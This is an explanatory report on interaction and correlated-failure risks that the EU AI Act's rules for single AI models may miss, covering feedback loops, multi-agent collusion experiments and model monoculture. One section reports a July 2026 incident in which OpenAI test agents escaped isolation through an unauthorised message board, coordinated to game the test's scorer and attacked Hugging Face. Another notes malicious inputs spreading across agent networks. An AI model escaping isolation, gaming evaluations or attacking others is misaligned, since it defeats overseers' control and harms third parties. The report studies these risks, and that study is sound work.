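# Interaction and correlated-failure risks under the EU AI Act's rules for single AI models

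## What does the EU AI Act require of a single model, and which risks might that miss?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of workplace tools. Companies with the most capable models have the heaviest duties under this chapter, and they must meet those duties separately for each of their own models.

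Some harms from AI don't fit that pattern. Two companies' systems can each work properly and still do damage when they interact, and a model that thousands of organisations rely on can fail all of them at once. How much of this harm the Act can cover depends partly on how it divides the AI industry into objects and roles.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's online edition of the Act defines both in *Article 3*. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.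 A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Suppose a developer in California trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it in Europe. Under the Act, that developer is the model's provider. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. A software firm in Lyon buys access to the model and builds a tool that ranks patients waiting in emergency departments by urgency. The firm is a downstream provider because it builds an AI system on a model, and it is also the provider of that system. A hospital in Lille that uses the tool under its own authority is the deployer.

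One company can hold more than one role. If the Californian developer built the triage tool itself, it would be the provider of both the model and the tool, and would still count as a downstream provider under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Lyon firm would not automatically take on a model provider's duties if it fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further, say on old triage notes). Those duties would ordinarily stay with the Californian developer.

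The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by use. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, requires transparency from chatbots and generators of synthetic content, and leaves the rest unregulated. Emergency triage is on the high-risk list in Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A triage tool that did diagnose might come under the Act's separate rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. For a high-risk tool, the Lyon firm must run a risk management system, keep logs, manage data quality and provide for human oversight. It must also register the tool in an EU database and give the hospital instructions for use.

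The Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent here means an AI system that plans several steps and carries them out using tools, with little human involvement between steps. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and usually count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

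### Which models carry the extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also give information about the model to downstream providers such as the Lyon firm. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

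The Act sets further duties for a smaller group of models, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It ties this legal term to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the term is narrower than "systemic risk" in finance. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can fall into this group.

The first way a model can belong to the group is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities, unless its provider can show otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. A chip performing a thousand trillion of them every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold. The Commission can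 change the threshold as technology develops, but it was still 10^25 in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026.

A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider may argue at that point that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

Under the other route, the Commission designates a model after deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the first route. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the criteria, which include the size of the training data set, the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and how many business users and end users it has.

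Both routes assign systemic-risk status to individual models. The compute presumption depends only on how much computation was used in training. It therefore covers a huge model with hardly any customers but not a smaller one used by half of Europe's hospitals, which would get the status only if the Commission designated it.

For a model in this group, Article 55(1) of the Act adds four duties. In the summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), they come to this:

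1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate the systemic risks that it may pose.
3. Monitor, report and address serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
4. Secure the model with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

In the triage example, all four duties fall on the Californian developer and none on the Lyon firm or the hospital. If a neighbouring hospital uses a tool that runs on a rival developer's model, the rival owes the same four duties for that model and carries out its own tests and risk assessment.

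### The Code of Practice

Article 55 states these duties briefly, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail. The Code's first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, address all providers of general-purpose models. Its third and last chapter, on safety and security, addresses what the European Commission calls the "limited number of providers of the most advanced models".

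The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that signs can therefore show that it meets its duties by following the Code. According to the Commission, this involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that never signs still has every duty in the Act and must find another way to prove compliance.

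A company that signs the Code can still be found in breach of the Act, though. Under EU product law, a company that follows an official harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies until someone shows that it doesn't. The Code gives no such presumption, as the legislators confirmed in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law better known as the AI Omnibus.

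### What applies now

The duties for general-purpose models, including the four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe that the Commission could impose fines under these rules only from 2 August 2026, so full enforcement began only a few months ago.

The European Union's Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products of Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

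At the end of 2026, the developer of the model in the triage example can already be fined for neglecting its duties, while the firm that turned the model into a hospital tool has another year before the high-risk requirements apply to it. The firm may have longer, because a tool lawfully on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the tool is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

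Supervision is divided the same way. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also supervises most systems that a model's provider, or another company in its corporate group, builds on that model. The Lyon firm is not part of the provider's group, so a national authority supervises its tool and the hospital's use of it.

### Three kinds of risk that belong to no single model

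*Recital 110* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists major accidents and "disruptions of critical sectors" among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. It describes these risks as growing with a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. It is less clear how the Act applies when such a disruption is caused by interactions between models, or by many places depending on the same one. Three hypothetical cases involving the hospital in Lille show the difficulty.

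Interaction risk is harm that arises from how several AI systems act on one another, even if each works as intended alone. For example, a hospital might use an agent to order saline, while its wholesaler uses an agent built on a different developer's model to divide stock among customers. In a bad week for flu, the hospital's agent orders extra, and the wholesaler's agent mistakes the increase for hoarding and cuts the hospital's allocation. The hospital's agent detects the shortfall and orders even more, as do the agents of neighbouring hospitals. Within days the wards have no saline, although the warehouse still has some. Neither agent malfunctioned, since one was meant to prevent shortages and the other to prevent hoarding. A developer who tested either model by itself could easily miss this risk, because the problem starts only when the other agent responds.

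Suppose the model inside the triage tool is also used in the region's ambulance dispatch software, the electricity grid's fault desk and a bank's payment checks. The developer releases an overnight update that makes the model drop decimal commas, which much of Europe uses where English has a point, so a temperature of 38,5 becomes 385. By morning the triage tool, the ambulance dispatchers, the grid operator and the bank are all getting nonsense, and the hospital can't rely on the ambulance service or the grid as its emergency plans assume. The bug would have been a nuisance in a single product, but it does more harm here because several critical services depend on the same model.

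The third case can arise without a common supplier. The Lille hospital and another across town use triage tools from different firms, built on different developers' models. But both models were trained on much the same text and underrate heart attacks that come without chest pain. A woman whom the first hospital sends home goes to the second to be safe, and the second tool makes the same mistake. If each tool missed one such case in a hundred and the misses were independent, both would miss the same patient about once in ten thousand. If the misses coincided completely, the rate would be one in a hundred, and the second hospital would add no protection.

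The bad update and the shared blind spot are both correlated failures, meaning that many deployments fail together more often than they would by chance, because the failures share a cause. They are possible when many organisations rely on one model, or on models so similar that they make the same errors, a condition called monoculture.

The cases differ in who could have foreseen the problem. In the case of the bad update, one company could at least have tested for the fault and known something about its customers. In the case of the shared blind spot, each developer can measure how often its own model is wrong, but it can't tell whether the errors coincide with a competitor's unless somebody compares the two. In the saline case, the relevant facts are spread across two developers, a wholesaler and several hospitals.

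The four duties allow a provider to consider other companies' models and how its own model's popularity affects the risk, but it is a separate question how far they require this. Each duty applies to one provider for one model, which leaves open who must assess the combined risk from all models.

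## How can AI systems that are safe alone cause harm together?

In the saline example, two agents each worked as intended but together left the wards without supplies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls the security of such systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe system.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together. Agents with different goals can end up in conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation in a setting that depends on competition, such as a market. The paper also lists seven conditions that make these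 failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, weak commitment and trust, goals or abilities that appear only in a group, and security holes that open when agents interact. In these terms, the saline shortage is a conflict driven by a feedback loop.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a system's output comes back to it as input. In 2011, two booksellers created an unusually clear example with pricing programs that two multiplications describe completely.

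That spring, the biologist Michael Eisen found that two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reproduces his account of reloading the page until the pattern was clear. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

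Each pricing rule made business sense. According to Eisen, as reported in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook presumably didn't have the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, so its mark-up had to cover that purchase.

Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. Profnath sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook responds with $126.84. The next day, profnath raises its price to $126.63 and bordeebook to $160.89. Each round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after *n* rounds the price is 100 × 1.268^*n* dollars. It passes a million dollars in round 39.

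The real prices followed this formula closely. Eisen recorded a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57. Applying the exact multipliers for eight more rounds gives a figure within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. The price reached that peak on 18 April, when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

The price climbs without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and sinks towards zero if it is below 1. If profnath's rival had also undercut, say at 0.99 times profnath's price, the same profnath program would have helped push the price down to pennies. So the runaway price came from the combination of the two rules, and somebody who checked profnath's program alone would have found a cautious rule that always set a price slightly below the competition's.

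Both programs arguably had a fault, since neither had a maximum price. This matters for rules that address one company at a time, because a ceiling in either program would have ended the spiral without any knowledge of the other. However, a ceiling limits the damage from a loop without revealing that the loop exists.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved far more money and happened much faster. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

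The regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to hedge shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Tying sales to volume normally avoids flooding a quiet market, since heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers.

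On the afternoon of the flash crash, the programs of high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report excerpted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because the selling program's rule tied its sales to trading volume, it was due to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in response to those trades, even though the high-frequency traders had kept only about 200.

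Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business found this explanation unconvincing, and Hammond and colleagues cite later research which concluded that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. The episode is therefore better evidence that interacting programs can amplify a shock than that they can start one. It also shows why speed matters, because people had little chance to step in before most of the damage was done.

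Similar loops could form on an electricity grid where AI agents trade power for homes and suppliers. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, written for the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a scenario in which trading agents herd together and make prices swing. These are constructed scenarios rather than observations, and Darius and colleagues say that research on the subject is just beginning.

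### Miscoordination and conflict

AI agents can share a goal, follow sensible rules and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as US rules require, and the other to pull over to the left, which they describe as the practice in India. In simulated traffic, the pair failed in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models, and repeatedly left the emergency vehicle without a clear path. Each model had learned its own convention properly and would presumably have passed a test of it alone.

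GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, though it could persist where agents have no time to communicate. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where greater ability may make the result worse because the problem comes from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

Shared resources are the standard example of conflict. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark described by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents fish a common lake, graze a common pasture or manage industrial pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced had a survival rate of only 54 percent, meaning that its agents used up the resource they depended on in nearly half of the cases. In such dilemmas, when one agent takes too much, the others often take more too,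 until nothing is left.

Current models might manage the lake much better, so the 54 percent figure is weak evidence about today's agents. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on weak models. An agent that serves its owner faithfully will still compete with agents that serve other owners, and making each agent more obedient doesn't resolve the owners' disagreements.

How an agent handles such a dilemma also seems to vary by model. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. Each group contained only one model, so the experiment couldn't show how a Claude agent behaves among less cooperative agents.

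### Errors passed from agent to agent

A chain of agents can lose information even if no single agent fails badly. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and tried to answer the questions using the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent at first to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

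If the loss had been spread evenly, each rewrite would have lost about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers. An editor might accept that from one rewrite, but eight in a row made the article unreliable, and a reader of the final version couldn't have told where a fact went missing. These models are old, and newer ones probably lose less at each step. But chains of agents have also grown longer, and small losses still compound.

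Instructions can degrade in the same way as facts. If one agent delegates a job to a second, which passes part of it to a third, a slight distortion of the goal at each step can leave the last agent doing something nobody asked for. The distortion can also be deliberate. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues, who simulated networks of up to a million agents and found that a malicious input given to one agent could spread to all of them through their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network, so the input would need only a few more steps to reach every agent in a much larger network.

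### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. If each expects that rivals will immediately respond to a price cut by cutting theirs, none has much to gain from cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it mostly escapes competition law, which focuses on communication between companies. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that a company's independent decision to adopt pricing software wouldn't break competition law in most jurisdictions.

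German petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on their margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Nobody had published a list of stations using the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as a jump in the number of daily price changes or a faster reaction to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

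Stations that buy new software may differ from the rest in other ways, and a simple comparison could mistake those differences for an effect of the software. The researchers therefore relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, on the theory that headquarters often helps to pay for new technology. On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, according to Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study. (Figures of 9 and 28 percent, which Hammond and colleagues repeat, come from an earlier working paper by Assad.)

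The increase in margins depended on local competition. Stations without a local competitor saw none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and the increase was then almost 40 percent compared with similar markets where none had adopted. Adopters in those markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

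This is hard to explain if the software was merely good at setting prices, because a station with no competitors should then have profited too. The effect seems to depend on interaction between competing stations. The data can't show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. If most of them had, the case is partly about a shared supplier, not only about interaction between unrelated systems.

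Researchers can choose which programs interact in a laboratory, and most have tested an algorithm against copies of itself. In 2024, for instance, Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in a simulated market with two sellers and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, without communicating.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used the same kind of market with four sellers and mixed the models, which came from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Each was its provider's cheapest version, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee tested 11 line-ups in 20 runs of 200 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist controlling all four sellers would have charged 2.05. At that price, each seller had an incentive to undercut the others. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the rest stayed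 at 2.05 would have raised its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduced each rival's profit to 0.08.

The table's middle column shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers captured when all four used the same model. Zero means competitive profit and 100 percent means monopoly profit.

| Model | Gain captured among copies | Behaviour in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | Opens lower than Gemini and follows rivals down, which makes markets less collusive |
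| Gemini | 72% | Opens and settles at the highest price, which makes markets more collusive |
| DeepSeek | 24% | Takes the largest share of the gain |
| GPT | None: prices drift above the monopoly level | Two such sellers are enough to stop prices from settling |

The tendency to collude thus varied greatly from model to model, and Lee treats it as a property of the model. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, but the effect depended heavily on which models were mixed. Markets made up entirely of Claude agents were the most collusive of the four, yet adding Claude to other models tended to reduce collusion. Mixed markets also revealed a weakness in Gemini that tests against copies of itself would have missed. Gemini kept prices up but gained little from it. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one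 time in five.

These were small models in a simplified market, and other experiments on mixing different models have produced conflicting results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents generally weaken tacit collusion, although a difference in model size can strengthen it because the smaller model follows the larger one's price. In a 2026 study described by Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A variety of suppliers may therefore not restore competition by itself.

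The experiments also gave conflicting results on the most obvious remedy, telling the agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a plain instruction lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and found that a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. An instruction that works in one market is evidently not a general safeguard.

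The same model can behave differently depending on how a business sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups. In the first, agents saw the raw history of all prices and chose a new price every round. They could keep prices high against copies of themselves. In the second, agents saw only a summary of their own profits and gave a range of prices with a probability for each, from which the market drew prices for a block of rounds. These agents moved towards the competitive price. In markets with mixed set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it.

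Under the Act's division of roles, the downstream provider that builds the pricing tool, or the shop that configures it, would usually make this kind of choice. The model's provider might never learn of it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing prompts and underlying models isn't enough.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

Until this year, most evidence on interacting language-model agents came from small simulations like these. In July 2026, many agents interacted in a way OpenAI had not intended and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

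OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 later took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, while stealing answers was apparently secondary. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received a task that was impossible to solve because of a flaw in the test.

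METR found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest. A few agents handed out work, and one issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

METR's conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. That was so much material that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why a model acts, so Lee declined to treat the pricing agents' explanations as evidence of what caused their behavior.

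Individual agents in the incident were already trying to cheat before they found each other, so this isn't a pure case of safe agents becoming dangerous together. A good test of one agent might have caught the cheating. But interaction turned scattered attempts into an organised project with hundreds of participants, and a test of one agent is much less likely to have predicted that scale.

All the agents belonged to OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an unreleased internal model was the main one involved. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The incident therefore shows interaction at scale and, to a small extent, between different models, but not between providers. OpenAI had all the agents on its own infrastructure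 and could give investigators their records. If half the agents had belonged to another company, neither company would have had all the agents' records.

### What a test of one model can detect

A developer can learn a good deal about interaction risk by testing its own model. It can run copies against each other, as in Lee's single-model markets, to see whether they keep prices high. It can also test a pricing agent against a scripted rival. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities do this before an algorithm reaches the market, and flag any algorithm that punishes a rival's price cut to keep prices high. The same approach would work for testing whether an agent tends to exhaust a shared resource or join other agents in cheating.

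Such tests show a system's general tendencies, but they can miss behavior that arises only between particular partners. In the small German markets, petrol stations' margins did not rise when one station adopted the software and its competitors did not, but they rose by almost 40 percent when the competitors adopted it too. A study limited to the first case would have missed that increase.

Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate agents against a varied population of other agents. Lee's experiment suggests that developers could do this without relying on competitors' goodwill. Lee, a researcher at a Korean university, accessed all four providers' models through their developer interfaces and collected 176,000 pricing decisions. A company that trains frontier models could certainly do the same.

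Simulated partners narrow the gap but don't close it, partly because there are so many combinations to test. Four models can fill four seats in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11, and ten models can fill them in 715 ways. If each of the ten has five possible configurations, the number rises to 292,825, and real businesses can configure an agent in many more than five ways.

Developers would not need to test every mix of models if a few behaviours predicted most of the outcomes. Lee's markets offer some hope of this, because much depended on how high a model set its opening price and how it responded when a rival undercut it. A developer can measure both with a few scripted rivals. However, Lee identified these behaviours after seeing the mixed markets, and it's unclear whether they would predict how stronger models would behave, or agents that do something other than set prices.

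A simulation must also be realistic enough to predict what will happen and still simple enough to run and analyse, which Hammond and colleagues regard as the basic difficulty. A fairly crude simulation would show the saline shortage, provided that the simulated hospitals order more whenever a delivery falls short. But the wholesaler's developer would have to know that real hospitals' agents do this, and check again whenever a hospital changed its settings or another provider updated its model.

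## How can many users of one model, or of similar models, fail at once?

In the saline shortage, agents caused harm by responding to one another. The bad update and the shared blind spot caused failures without such interaction, because the services used the same model or similarly trained ones. Services with unrelated models can also fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure, such as a cloud company's data centres.

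The remedy depends on the cause. If a hospital keeps a second developer's model in reserve, that backup protects it against a faulty update to the main one. The backup may not help if both models share a blind spot, or if both run in the same data centre and the cloud service fails.

### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose *N* hospitals each use an AI triage tool that has a probability *p* of failing on any given day. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two hospitals' tools. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two tools always fail together.

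The expected number of failures per day is *Np*, whatever *r* is. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, does depend on *r*:

Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Each hospital contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pair of hospitals adds an amount proportional to *r*. A hundred hospitals form 4,950 pairs, so even a weak correlation can add a lot to the variance. The table shows the results for 100 hospitals when *p* is 1 percent.

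| Correlation *r* | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation | Chance that ten or more fail on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | About 1 in 13 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |

The odds in the middle row hold if the correlation comes from a rare fault that stops all hundred tools at once. Other patterns of failure with the same *r* would give different odds, because *r* determines the variance but not the exact chance of a bad day.

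If failures were independent, the tool would fail at ten hospitals on the same day about once every 36,000 years. With full correlation, it would fail at all hundred on three or four days a year. A test of the tool would show the same 1 percent failure rate in every row of the table, because testing one model measures only *p*. Estimating *r* requires records from at least two deployments, covering the same days or the same patients.

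Adding more hospitals doesn't solve the problem either. The variance of the *share* of hospitals that fail is *p*(1 − *p*) × ((1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*). As *N* grows, (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks but *r* stays the same, so a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*r* remains. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for groups of AI agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and call the part that remains a floor.

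### Why organisations converge on one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even under normal conditions, not just in rare disasters. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

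If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the firms rank independently, it often gets its own first choice, which under the model's conditions is better on average than the algorithm's second choice. Independent rankings thus add information that a shared ranking lacks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. They consider a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm, and find the level of accuracy at which the firm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own ranking. At that level, the firm would do better if both firms used their own rankings, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than if neither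 had adopted it.

The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later analysis of a hiring market, puts a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that type. The original argument also depends on firms competing for the same people, which hospitals using a triage tool generally don't do. Its broader lesson is that each organisation can have good reasons to pick the most accurate model, and none of them has to make up for the variety that the group loses.

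### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure whether separate systems fail the same people. It defines a systemic failure as one where every system a person deals with fails that person. The measure divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the two triage tools in Lille, the measure would be 1 if their misses were independent and 100 if they coincided completely.

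The researchers tested how shared training data affects this measure. They trained small models to make several predictions about the same people, such as credit risk and loan size, using German credit records and US census data. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own sample of the same data set. Sharing records generally, though not always, made the failures overlap more. The models' error rates stayed nearly identical, so checking accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

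Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Image classifiers that shared the base model CLIP had less overlap in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. With text classifiers, the overlap depended on how the researchers adapted the base model, and was greatest when they left it unchanged and trained only a final layer on top. These models were tiny by current standards, but the experiment suggests that two downstream providers that build on one model won't necessarily make all the same errors.

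Evidence on large language models comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second test with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing.

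Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hospital that bought both models as a safeguard would have gained almost no variety.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. The measure is:

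κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would choose the same answer. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

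Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern outside multiple-choice tests. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar among more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over many models could cut the variance of this remaining part by only about half. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

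The same experiments show that similarity can be useful. When the AI traders in the simulated markets had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how well they followed instructions. It still shows that one piece of bad information can mislead many similar models at once.

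### Similar models or just hard questions?

Two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) accounts for this in a reanalysis of the data from Kim and colleagues, a study Garg also worked on. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. Allowing for difficulty sharply reduced the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

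That doesn't settle the matter, because the method learns which questions are hard from the models themselves. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they all get wrong look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. When they analysed those models alone, the correlation between them almost disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models. Strong monoculture is therefore the hardest to detect. In the larger and more varied data set, models clustered by developer and family in a way that question difficulty couldn't explain, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture.

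When two tools miss the same patient, the second has given no protection, whether the models share a blind spot or the case is hard for any model. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a blind spot, a differently trained model might catch the case. If the case is hard for any model, buying another one would waste money, and the hospital needs a better test or a doctor's examination.

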